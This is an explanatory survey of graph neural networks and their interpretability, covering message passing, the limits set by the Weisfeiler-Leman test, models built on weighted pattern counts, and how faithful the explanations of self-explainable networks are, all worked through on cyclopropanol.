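# Graph neural networks built on rules and subgraph patterns, and how far their weights explain them

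## Message-passing networks and why their reasons are hard to read

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes and edges that each join two nodes. Researchers and companies use these models to predict the properties of molecules, recommend products and forecast traffic. Most of them work by message passing, in which every node repeatedly updates a list of numbers using the lists of its neighbours. They often predict well, but the reason for any one prediction is spread over thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a structure a chemist could identify. A smaller family of models starts with named structures, such as triangles, rings of a given length, or a carbon and an oxygen three bonds apart, and attaches learned weights to those. These models are appealing because a weight on triangles looks like a statement about triangles.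 The main questions about them are when that reading is sound and what exactly the statement is about.

A molecule can serve as a running example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node's label is its chemical element, which the network receives as a feature vector, a short list of numbers. If only carbon and oxygen occur, carbon can be (1, 0) and oxygen (0, 1). In graph classification, the network assigns the whole graph to a class, such as "causes mutations in bacteria" or "does not". Training uses molecules whose class is already known and adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match those classes as closely as possible.

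### One round of message passing

Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, catalogue more than 200 architectures, which differ chiefly in the rule for where information moves and with what weight. One version needs little notation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proposed the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, whose update is

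$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The number $\epsilon$ sets how much weight the node's own vector gets. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small, ordinary neural network that multiplies its input by matrices of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function between multiplications. Each round, or layer, has its own perceptron, which all nodes share.

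Cyclopropanol is small enough to work through by hand. Without its hydrogens, it has four nodes: three carbons, *a*, *b* and *c*, in a ring, and an oxygen *d* bonded to *a*. We set $\epsilon$ to zero and use a perceptron with a single made-up weight matrix that turns $(x, y)$ into $(x - y,\; 2y - \tfrac{1}{2}x)$, with any negative result replaced by zero.

| Node | Own vector | Sum over neighbours | Total | New vector |
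|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (carbon) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| *b* (carbon) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| *c* (carbon) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| *d* (oxygen) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.5) |

To classify the molecule, the network needs one vector for the whole graph, and the step that produces it is pooling (also readout). The simplest kind adds up the node vectors of the last round,

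$$h_G = \sum_{v} h_v^{(K)},$$

which gives (8, 2) for cyclopropanol after one round. Other networks take the mean or the maximum. A last set of weights, say ½ and −1, then turns the pooled vector into a score: 4 − 2 = 2. If positive scores mean "mutagenic", the network has classified the molecule.

### Where the reasons disappear

The 2 is hard to explain from the calculation. The output weight ½ multiplies the 8, which is the sum of 2, 3, 3 and 0. Atom *b* supplied one of the 3s because it is a carbon with two carbon neighbours and no oxygen next to it. But the middle carbon of propane, which has no ring, would get the same vector, (3, 0). A chemist who suspects that the strained three-membered ring is responsible will find no number in the calculation that represents the ring. The weights don't help either, because they aren't specific to this molecule. The −1 in the first row of the matrix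 acts on all four atoms here and on every atom of every other molecule, so it means something like "subtract oxygen from carbon, everywhere".

A second round makes this worse. Atom *b* now adds its own (3, 0) to the (2, 0.5) from *a* and the (3, 0) from *c*, and a new matrix mixes the total. Xu and colleagues describe a node's vector after $k$ rounds as encoding a rooted subtree: the node, its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on to depth $k$. In the tree for *b*, atom *b* appears again at depth two, once under *a* and once under *c*, and nothing marks these entries as the root atom.

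Some algebra makes the point exact. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, note that if one ignores the nonlinear steps, a network of $L$ layers computes roughly

$$H^{(L)} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde{A}^k X\, \Theta_k,$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are neighbours, rescaled by their degrees) and each $\Theta_k$ is a matrix of learned coefficients. The power $\tilde{A}^k$ collects walks of $k$ steps. A learned coefficient therefore belongs to a walk length and a pair of feature channels. The walk *b–a–c–b* goes round the triangle, while *b–a–d–a* wanders out to the oxygen and back. Both have three steps and end on a carbon, so the same coefficients apply to both.

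The nonlinear steps could in principle separate such things again. To test whether training makes them do so, Pertl and colleagues used artificial graphs containing triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. One class required a triangle and a hexagon, the other a square and a pentagon. They trained three-layer networks with 16 numbers per node, more than enough for four separate detectors. They then fitted a linear probe for each shape, which finds the direction in the node vectors that best indicates that a node lies in that shape. With mean pooling, at least two of the four directions were nearly parallel (cosine above 0.9) in 88% of runs for the common graph convolutional network (GCN) and in 44% for GIN. Triangles usually paired with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Networks could still reach high accuracy, so a network need not keep a separate direction for each shape, even when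 the answer depends on all four. These are toy graphs, but there is little reason to expect clearer separation with real molecules, where the relevant shapes have not been chosen to be few and distinct.

Pooling then adds the node vectors together. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, object that this reduces a graph to a "bag of vectors", in which a positive signal from one part of the molecule can cancel a negative one from another. But Xu and colleagues prove that a sum can keep different collections of node vectors distinct if the network first encodes them suitably, whereas a mean or a maximum discards information about how often a vector occurs. The sum may therefore preserve all the information and still be hard to read. Explanation methods applied after training mostly report which nodes or edges mattered, without showing how the network used them.

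### A ring and two triangles

Some structural information never enters the vectors at all. The usual yardstick here is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman procedure, or 1-WL test, a quick check from 1968 of whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning identical up to a renaming of the nodes. It works with colours in place of vectors. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, sets out the steps:

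1. Give every node a colour that stands for its label.
2. Give every node a new colour that depends on its old colour and on the colours of its neighbours, repeats included. Two nodes share a new colour only if they agree on both.
3. Count the nodes of each colour in the two graphs. If the tallies differ, the graphs are not isomorphic.
4. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the colours stop splitting. If the tallies still agree, the verdict is only "possibly isomorphic".

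On cyclopropanol, the procedure starts with two colours and has three after one round, because *a* has an oxygen neighbour and the other carbons do not. Atoms *b* and *c* keep the same colour in every later round, which is correct because they are mirror images.

Six nodes with identical features can be joined as a single ring or as two separate triangles. In both graphs, every node starts with the same colour and has exactly two neighbours of that colour. Every node therefore receives the same new colour, and further rounds don't distinguish them either. Both tallies are six nodes of one colour, so the test cannot tell the graphs apart.

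GIN cannot tell the two graphs apart either. If every node starts with the feature 1, each node's total in the first round is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in both the ring and the triangles, and the shared perceptron turns every 3 into the same vector $z$. In the next round, every node's total is $3z$, and pooling adds six copies of the same vector for either graph. No choice of weights, vector length or number of layers can change this, although one graph contains two triangles and the other none. The graphs also differ in their number of connected components, which Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants*, give as an example of a trivial function that message passing cannot express when all nodes have the same features.

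Xu and colleagues proved in general that whenever a network of this kind gives two graphs different vectors, the 1-WL test also tells them apart. These networks fail on triangles because nodes have no identity in the computation, as Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power*. A neighbour's vector may reflect that the neighbour has two neighbours of its own, but it does not record whether one of them is also adjacent to the receiving node, which would complete a triangle.

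It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) point out that the test separates almost all pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, so by that standard ordinary networks are already close to the maximum. They also prove that message passing cannot count the induced occurrences of any connected pattern with three or more nodes (an induced occurrence has exactly the pattern's edges and no others between the chosen nodes). Such patterns matter to chemists because functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms, often indicate how a molecule behaves. The pairs that the test cannot separate also include real molecules, and Sato gives the example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, both C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond.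 In each molecule, two adjacent carbons have three carbon neighbours each, and the other eight carbons match up in the same way, so a message-passing network with these inputs must put both molecules in the same class.

The ceiling holds only under the conditions that Navuluru and colleagues list, including that nodes carry no identifiers and that the pooling step receives only the node vectors. One of the conditions is easy to break by giving each node an extra feature, the number of triangles that contain it. The ring's nodes then receive 0 and the triangles' nodes receive 1. (In the experiment with four shapes, random bridges between the shapes gave nodes unequal degrees, which is presumably how plain message passing could tell the shapes apart.) But adding the triangle count does not make the network easier to read, because the first layer mixes it with the other features.

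### Distance and depth

Each layer moves information by one edge. If an oxygen matters because of a nitrogen four bonds away, the network needs at least four layers before the oxygen's vector can depend on the nitrogen. By then, information about the nitrogen has passed through four sets of weights and been mixed with information about the rest of the neighbourhood. The number of nodes within reach can also grow exponentially with depth while the vectors keep a fixed length, a bottleneck called over-squashing.

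Deep stacks also suffer from over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes the node vectors more and more alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Navuluru and colleagues, 2025) restates a bound on how far a GCN's node vectors can stay from a uniform state. Each layer multiplies that distance by at most $s\mu$, where $s$ is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector and $\mu$ depends on the shape of the graph. If $s\mu$ is 0.8, less than 3% of the original distance can remain after 16 layers.

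Adding layers can sharply reduce accuracy. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, trained GCNs on Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, to predict the subject of each paper. Accuracy was 77.1% with 2 layers, 36.0% with 8 and 31.9% with 16. They nevertheless doubt that over-smoothing is as much of a practical obstacle as many researchers believe. A variant that feeds the original features back in at every layer scored 76.3% with both 2 and 64 layers, so the extra layers didn't improve accuracy even when the collapse was prevented. They suggest this is because the useful information mostly lies close by in the graph, which may well be right for Cora. The network is still hard to read, because even a two-layer model has the mixing described above, and a relation that does span four bonds still has no weight of its own.

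### Naming the structures first

The alternative reverses the order of work. Somebody first fixes a list of patterns, small structures such as a triangle, a cycle of a given length, or a pair of labelled atoms at a given distance. A program counts how often each pattern $P$ occurs in the graph $G$, and training then learns one weight per pattern. In its simplest form the score is

$$s(G) = \beta + \sum_{P} w_P\, c_P(G),$$

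where $c_P(G)$ is the pattern count, $w_P$ the learned weight and $\beta$ a constant. For the six-node example, the triangle count is 0 for the ring and 2 for the pair of triangles, so any nonzero weight on triangles separates the two graphs at once, provided no other term happens to cancel it.

Cyclopropanol has one triangle, one carbon–oxygen pair at distance 1 and two such pairs at distance 2. Suppose training produced the weights 1.5, −0.4 and 0.3, with $\beta$ at zero. The score is then 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.7, and most of it comes from the ring. Each weight here is the amount that one more occurrence of a particular structure adds to the score, whereas the weights in the message-passing version determined how to combine features, in the same way at every atom.

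The list of patterns has to be chosen or generated somehow, and counting large patterns can take a lot of computation. A structure missing from the list can affect the score only through listed patterns that tend to occur alongside it. The weight also means that one more triangle adds 1.5 *if all the other counts stay the same*, which they seldom do in a molecule. Removing the bond between *b* and *c* in cyclopropanol breaks the triangle and leaves both carbon–oxygen counts unchanged, but removing the bond between *a* and *b* instead also moves one of the carbon–oxygen pairs from distance 2 to distance 3.

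## Interpretable models and explanations added to opaque ones

Researchers apply the word "interpretable" to weighted sums of pattern counts, but also to post-hoc explainers and self-explainable networks. Post-hoc explainers are separate programs that take a trained message-passing network and search its input for the part behind a prediction. Self-explainable networks select a subgraph, or compare the graph with learned examples, before they classify it. In both cases a message-passing network makes the prediction and the user sees a highlighted piece of the graph, whereas with a pattern sum the user sees the arithmetic that produced the prediction. The difference matters because several studies have found that highlighted pieces often don't show what the network used.

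### How a piece of the graph gets highlighted

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed the first general post-hoc explainer for these networks. Given a trained network and one prediction, it looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that maximises

$$MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K.$$

$MI$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the predicted class and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network no longer changes, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find a small subgraph on which the network is as certain as possible. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales the messages along it. It adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to keep the predicted class probable, with a penalty on their total, and then drops the edges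 with low values. In molecules it picked out rings and NO₂ groups. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) write in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* that most explainers still aim to preserve the prediction under a size limit. They object that this approach neglects whether the explanation contains familiar motifs and whether it survives small changes to the graph.

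A subgraph-selecting network builds the highlighting into the model. An extractor $q$ scores the graph's edges or nodes and keeps those with high scores. A classifier $f$ receives only what the extractor kept, so the prediction is $f(q(G))$. Training adjusts both together. Training SMGNN, for example, minimises the classification error plus $\beta\,|G_s|/|G|$, where $G_s$ is the selected subgraph and $\beta$ sets how heavily its size is penalised. GISST has a similar penalty, while GSAT limits how much information the selection carries.

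Prototype networks such as ProtGNN learn a few vectors for each class, called prototypes, that stand for training graphs or parts of them. They classify a new graph by its similarity to these prototypes, and the explanation is the part of the graph that matched.

Selecting first is appealing because the classifier receives only the selected part of the graph. The reason for its answer may still lie partly outside that selection, because the extractor is usually a message-passing network too and has received the whole graph.

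### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed, and plausible if it agrees with what people know or have annotated as the true reason. Suppose a network has learned to classify every molecule with an oxygen atom as mutagenic, and an explainer highlights the three-membered ring of cyclopropanol. A chemist who already suspects strained rings will find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful. Deleting the oxygen while keeping the ring flips the prediction, so the ring is not sufficient for it. Breaking the ring while keeping the oxygen leaves the prediction unchanged, so the ring is not necessary either. Highlighting the oxygen would pass both tests, but the chemist would probably find that explanation implausible.

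Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, turn the two tests into scores. For an explanation $R$,

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = e^{-p_{\text{out}}}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - e^{-p_{\text{in}}},$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that a random change outside $R$ alters the predicted class, and $p_{\text{in}}$ is the same for a change inside $R$. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either is zero. (Necessity cannot exceed $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, so these scores don't read as percentages.) Other researchers delete different things and count differently, and the choice matters. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that an explanation can do well on one such measure and badly on another.

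Plausibility is much easier to check, because it only takes an expert or an annotated dataset. Huang and Kasai (2026), in *Self-Interpretable Subgraph Neural Network with Deep Reinforcement Walk Exploration*, support their network's explanations with case studies in which the selected subgraphs agree with domain knowledge, which is evidence only of plausibility. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare with outside artificial data. An accurate explanation may also disagree with domain knowledge if the network has learned something odd. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) presents a method that generates a graph typical of those a network assigns to a class. For a class defined by four nodes all joined to each other, the generated graph did not match the true motif. It suggested that the network only checked whether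 every node had three neighbours of other colours, in which case the explanation was accurate despite being implausible.

### The smallest subgraph that keeps the class

What kind of subgraph does the training of a selecting network actually favour? Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues answer this for an idealised case. They assume that the classifier half gives the right class for any graph it receives, that the whole network is always correct, and that the extractor either keeps an edge fully or drops it. The classification error is then already as low as it can be, which leaves the size penalty as the only thing to reduce. So the loss is at its minimum exactly when the extractor returns a smallest subgraph that has the same class as the whole graph. They call this a trivial explanation. (The title for it in the published abstract of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* is the politer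 "minimal explanation".)

The smallest subgraph that satisfies a rule can have a faithfulness of 0. In a triangle with nodes *u*, *v* and *w*, a single edge, say *uv*, is the smallest subgraph that satisfies the rule "the graph has at least one edge". No change to the rest of the triangle can alter the class while *uv* is there, so sufficiency is $e^0 = 1$. But deleting *uv* doesn't alter the class either, because *uw* and *vw* remain. Necessity is therefore $1 - e^0 = 0$, and faithfulness is also 0.

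If the rule is instead "no node is isolated", the smallest subgraph that satisfies it is again a single edge. If a test deletes each of the other two edges with probability ½, node *w* ends up isolated a quarter of the time, and sufficiency falls to $e^{-1/4}$, about 0.78. Necessity is still zero. More importantly, on any graph that satisfies both rules, every edge is a trivial explanation under either rule, so somebody who sees only the explanations cannot tell which rule the network follows. On a graph with three nodes and one edge, which fails the second rule, any of the three nodes qualifies as an explanation because each is isolated when taken alone, even though only one is isolated in the full graph.

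The necessity score of zero in the first example is a less serious problem than it appears. One edge is enough to prove that a graph has an edge, but it scores zero because either of the other two would also prove it. Only an explanation that included every edge of the graph would score above zero, and it would not be helpful. The result that two different rules share their explanations is a more serious problem, but it does not arise for every task. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that if the class depends only on whether some motif is present, a trivial explanation for a positive graph stays sufficient whatever else of the graph one adds back. Many chemical questions have roughly this form, and for those a subgraph is a reasonable explanation to ask for.

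### A code in place of a reason

The idealised argument assumes that the classifier half judges the selected subgraph on its merits. In practice the two halves train together and can settle on a private code. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, construct a dataset in which each graph consists of randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Consider this network:

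1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

This network is always right and its explanations are as small as possible, but they are useless because every graph contains both a green and a violet node. The extractor does the counting, and the explanation conveys only the result. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier would not change any predictions. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution reaches the lowest possible loss in five published designs, including GSAT and SMGNN, provided the extractor selects each node either fully or not at all and every graph contains nodes that can encode the prediction.

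Training may not find a particular solution even if that solution reaches the lowest loss, so the researchers trained three designs in the ordinary way on four datasets, with settings that favoured small explanations. The third design, DIR, keeps a fixed share of the nodes. In what they call the Extension Sufficiency Test, they then kept each explanation fixed, added back various parts of the rest of the graph, and rejected the explanation if the predicted class ever changed.

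| Data | Network | Accuracy | What it highlighted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes | 70.2% |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% |
| Sentences, by sentiment | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and stop words | 49.5% |
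| Sentences, by sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% |
| Sentences, by sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole graph | 0.0% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | SMGNN | 77.9% | Single, weakly informative atoms | 75.2% |

The same design, SMGNN, gave sensible explanations for sentences and useless ones for digits, with good accuracy in both cases, so a user cannot judge the explanations from the architecture or the accuracy. Poor explanations are partly due to the settings. Azzolin and colleagues made DIR keep only 1% of the nodes in the coloured graphs, instead of the usual 50%, and so tight a limit leaves little room for a faithful selection. With a looser limit, by contrast, the extractor also gives high scores to irrelevant edges, and training from different random starting points yields different explanations, as Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness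 of Self-Interpretable GNNs*.

The test can reject good explanations, because adding back half a molecule may produce a graph unlike any in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms in exchange for catching more bad explanations. The test also can't detect superfluous material, so GSAT could return entire sentences and have none rejected. Older tests miss many more bad explanations. One that keeps only the explanation and deletes everything else never exposes the green node, because a lone green node leaves red and blue tied at zero and the extractor returns green again. On networks that Azzolin and colleagues had trained to give uninformative explanations for MUTAG, a standard necessity measure rejected about 5% of the explanations, and the new test rejected 94–97%.

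### Worse than a random piece of the graph

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compares each explanation's faithfulness score with that of a random subgraph of the same size from the same graph, because the score means little on its own. The paper tests GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, a prototype network that compares individual nodes, on two sets of molecules and two artificial datasets, with five runs of each.

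On an artificial dataset in which the class depends on whether a graph contains a house-shaped motif or a five-node cycle, one version of PIGNN classified every test graph correctly. Removing its explanation changed whether the answer was correct in 1% of cases, compared with 50% for removing a random subgraph. On molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain from the blood, GISST reached 87% accuracy, but its explanations did worse than random ones on all three measures, although two of the differences were well within the spread between runs. The same version of PIGNN beat the random baseline on those molecules, where keeping only the explanation changed the outcome in 7% of cases, compared with 20% for keeping only a random subgraph. No design did well throughout. The MUTAG results are too noisy to add much, since the dataset has 188 molecules and the test set is a tenth of them,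 or about 19.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest a reason for the prototype networks' results. The final step is transparent because it derives the class from the similarities to the prototypes, so an explanation in terms of prototypes is faithful by construction. But each prototype is a vector, which the program has to translate into nodes and edges to show the user, and no exact translation exists. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, report a related failure for whole classes. When they masked the prototypes that ProtGNN and a similar network weighted most heavily, the predictions hardly changed.

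### Networks that do not reproduce their own explanations

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that these networks often produce a different explanation when given only the subgraph picked out by their first explanation. If that subgraph contained everything that mattered, the explanation should stay the same. They measured the difference between the two sets of scores for GSAT and SMGNN on four datasets with annotated explanations. Most of the change was in the scores of edges or nodes that the annotators had marked as unimportant, while the scores of important ones stayed fairly stable.

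Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that message passing itself causes the inconsistency. The extractor computes an edge's score from the vectors of the nodes at its ends, and these vectors depend on the surrounding edges. Weakening those edges therefore changes the score, even though the network's weights stay the same. The researchers propose that some edges have steady scores because they carry a signal of their own, while the scores of other edges come from their surroundings. In an experiment with SMGNN, a stronger size penalty made even the important edges depend on their surroundings, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81% at the strongest setting. This result fits their account, but it is only a correlation on one artificial dataset.

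Both groups of researchers use this inconsistency to improve the explanations. One method freezes the part of the network that computes the node vectors, then trains the extractor and classifier so that the second explanation matches the first. The second method needs no training. It runs the extractor twice and lowers each edge's score in proportion to how much the score changed between runs. With a strength setting of 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and now ranks above it. The second method adds about 4–6% to the computing time.

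These methods clean up explanations, and the results look better on the annotated datasets, but it is less certain that they make explanations more faithful. Tai and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation will be self-consistent, but a self-consistent explanation may not be faithful. For example, the extractor in the network with the green and violet code could be given one more instruction, to return whatever node is there if there are no red or blue nodes. The network would then reproduce all its explanations perfectly, and its predictions would stay the same when only the explanation remains, but the explanations would be just as uninformative as before.

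A second experiment with feedback supports the same conclusion. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) passed GSAT's edge scores back through its extractor several times. Each graph in their benchmark joins a motif, which determines the class, to a larger base structure that usually goes with that motif in training but not in the test. They measured explanations by the chance that an edge of the true motif ranks above an edge outside it. With GIN as the underlying network and the strongest misleading correlation, this chance rose from 72% to 80%, while three-class accuracy went from 44.2% to 44.0%. With a different network and a weaker correlation, accuracy rose from 43% to 52%, but results varied widely between runs. GIN was wrong more than half the time, so it was evidently not making good use of the motif. Its explanations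 became more plausible because they highlighted the motif more clearly, but there is no sign here that they described the network any better.

### Answers that are not subgraphs

Some of these failures occur because a rule such as "more blue than red" can't be expressed as a subgraph. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues therefore add a small linear model alongside the subgraph-selecting network. The linear model sums the graph's node features and multiplies the totals by learned weights, and another component learns how much to rely on each model. On a red-and-blue counting task, the combined model relied on the linear part alone. Accuracy stayed at 99–100% without the subgraph part but fell to 50% without the linear part, whose weights could be read directly as the counting rule. On graphs that differed from the training data, the combination usually did better than the selecting network alone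 (100% against 85% in one counting test), but it did worse on one motif test (43% against 62%).

In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) keep subgraphs but give them more structure. Their network groups a graph's nodes into several soft clusters, computes an importance score for each cluster, and classifies the graph from the list of scores. They evaluate the network partly by concept completeness, which is how well a decision tree can predict the class from the network's concepts alone. This tests whether the concepts contain enough information but not whether they mean anything, since the green and violet code would get a perfect score.

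### What makes a model readable

The linear part of that combined model succeeds where the highlighted subgraphs fail because it meets three requirements that a model built on patterns must also meet.

An explanation must be complete, meaning that the listed contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score. The pattern sum for cyclopropanol meets this condition because its three terms were the whole computation. In the network with the green and violet code, the classifier is easy to read, but all the counting happens in the extractor, so the classifier alone does not give a complete explanation. Completeness alone is not enough. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes message-passing networks whose predictions break down exactly into one contribution per node and feature. The coefficients differ from graph to graph, so the breakdown explains one prediction at a time and gives no fixed weight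 that could be read as a general rule.

The model must also be small enough to inspect, and how small depends on whether one wants to explain a single prediction or audit the whole model. With ten elements, a model that has a weight for every pair of elements at every distance from 1 to 10 has 550 weights. Auditing all of them before using the model is a lot of work, and few people will do it. Explaining the model's prediction for cyclopropanol is easy, because that molecule contains only three of the combinations: two carbons at distance 1, and a carbon and an oxygen at distances 1 and 2.

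Finally, the parts must mean something to the reader, and a part's label can be misleading. Liu and colleagues' own model, GraphOracle, learns a table of weights with one entry per class and subgraph, which looks much like a list of pattern weights. Those weights are based on the similarity between the subgraph's vector and the whole graph's vector, both computed by GIN layers. If all nodes have the same features and the six-node ring is one of the listed subgraphs, the pair of triangles that GIN cannot distinguish from the ring counts as a perfect match, although it contains no six-node ring.

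## Patterns in graphs: what is counted, at what cost, and what it distinguishes

A label such as "triangle" or "chain of three atoms" is ambiguous without a rule for counting it, and researchers use several. Cyclopropanol has a ring of carbons *a*, *b* and *c*, with an oxygen *d* attached to *a*, and is small enough that we can apply every rule by hand.

### Counting one molecule in several ways

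A chain of three atoms consists of two bonds that share an atom. In cyclopropanol, three pairs of bonds meet at *a*, one at *b* and one at *c*, which makes five chains. This is the non-induced count, which Chen and colleagues call the subgraph count. Three of the five chains lie inside the ring, where a third bond joins their end atoms. The induced count excludes these, so only *b–a–d* and *c–a–d* remain.

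| Pattern (elements ignored) | Non-induced count | Induced count | Induced occurrences containing *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4 | 4 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Chain of three atoms | 5 | 2 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Chain of four atoms | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Star (one atom bonded to three others) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Triangle with one atom attached | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

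The choice of counting rule can reverse the effect of a weight. Suppose a molecule is a single chain of three atoms. Joining its two ends raises the non-induced count of such chains from 1 to 3 but lowers the induced count from 1 to 0. With a positive weight on the count, this change would therefore raise the score in a model that uses non-induced counts and lower it in one that uses induced counts.

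The last column gives participation counts, which Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, define as the number of induced occurrences that contain the node. The triangle entries sum to 3 because each triangle is counted once at each of its corners, so dividing by 3 gives the count for the whole graph. Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting*, also separate the roles a node can play. Atom *a* is the middle of both induced chains and *d* is an end of both, so counting by role distinguishes these atoms even though their participation counts are equal.

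*Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing* (Seiffarth, 2026) defines distance triples as $(l(v),\, l(w),\, d(v,w))$, where $l$ gives a node's label and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two nodes. The triples do not record what lies between the nodes. Cyclopropanol, for example, has three carbon–carbon pairs at distance 1, one carbon–oxygen pair at distance 1 and two at distance 2. The triples are ordered, so "carbon, oxygen, 2" and "oxygen, carbon, 2" can have different weights.

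The colours in the 1-WL test, often called Weisfeiler-Leman labels, are another kind of pattern. Each colour stands for a tree of neighbours as deep as the number of rounds, so counting the nodes of each colour counts neighbourhood trees. After one round, cyclopropanol has three colours, with counts of 1 (atom *a*), 2 (*b* and *c*) and 1 (the oxygen).

### Graph kernels were already weighted sums

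Researchers classified graphs by such counts well before graph neural networks became popular. Their tool was the graph kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two graphs. Many kernels are simply the dot product of two lists of counts:

$$K(G,G') = \sum_P c_P(G)\,c_P(G').$$

The shortest-path kernel, which Borgwardt and Kriegel published in 2005, can use distance triples as its patterns. Ethanol without its hydrogens is the chain C–C–O, which has one carbon–carbon pair at distance 1, one carbon–oxygen pair at distance 1 and one carbon–oxygen pair at distance 2. Cyclopropanol has 3, 1 and 2 of these pairs, respectively, so the similarity of the two molecules is 3·1 + 1·1 + 2·1 = 6. In 2009, Shervashidze and colleagues added the graphlet kernel, which counts small induced patterns. In 2011, they added the Weisfeiler-Leman subtree kernel, which counts the labels from every round up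 to a chosen depth.

The usual classifier for kernels is the support vector machine. It scores a new graph by its similarity to the training graphs $G_i$, each of which has a class $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and a learned coefficient $\alpha_i$. Substituting the dot product gives

$$s(G) = \beta + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(G_i,G) = \beta + \sum_P \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, c_P(G_i)\Big)\, c_P(G).$$

The expression in the large brackets is fixed after training. It is the weight $w_P$, so the score is the weighted sum of pattern counts introduced at the start. A linear classifier on these counts is therefore already a pattern-weighting model, although the program may never compute the weights explicitly. This holds only when the similarity is a plain dot product, because applying a nonlinear function to it would mix the patterns again.

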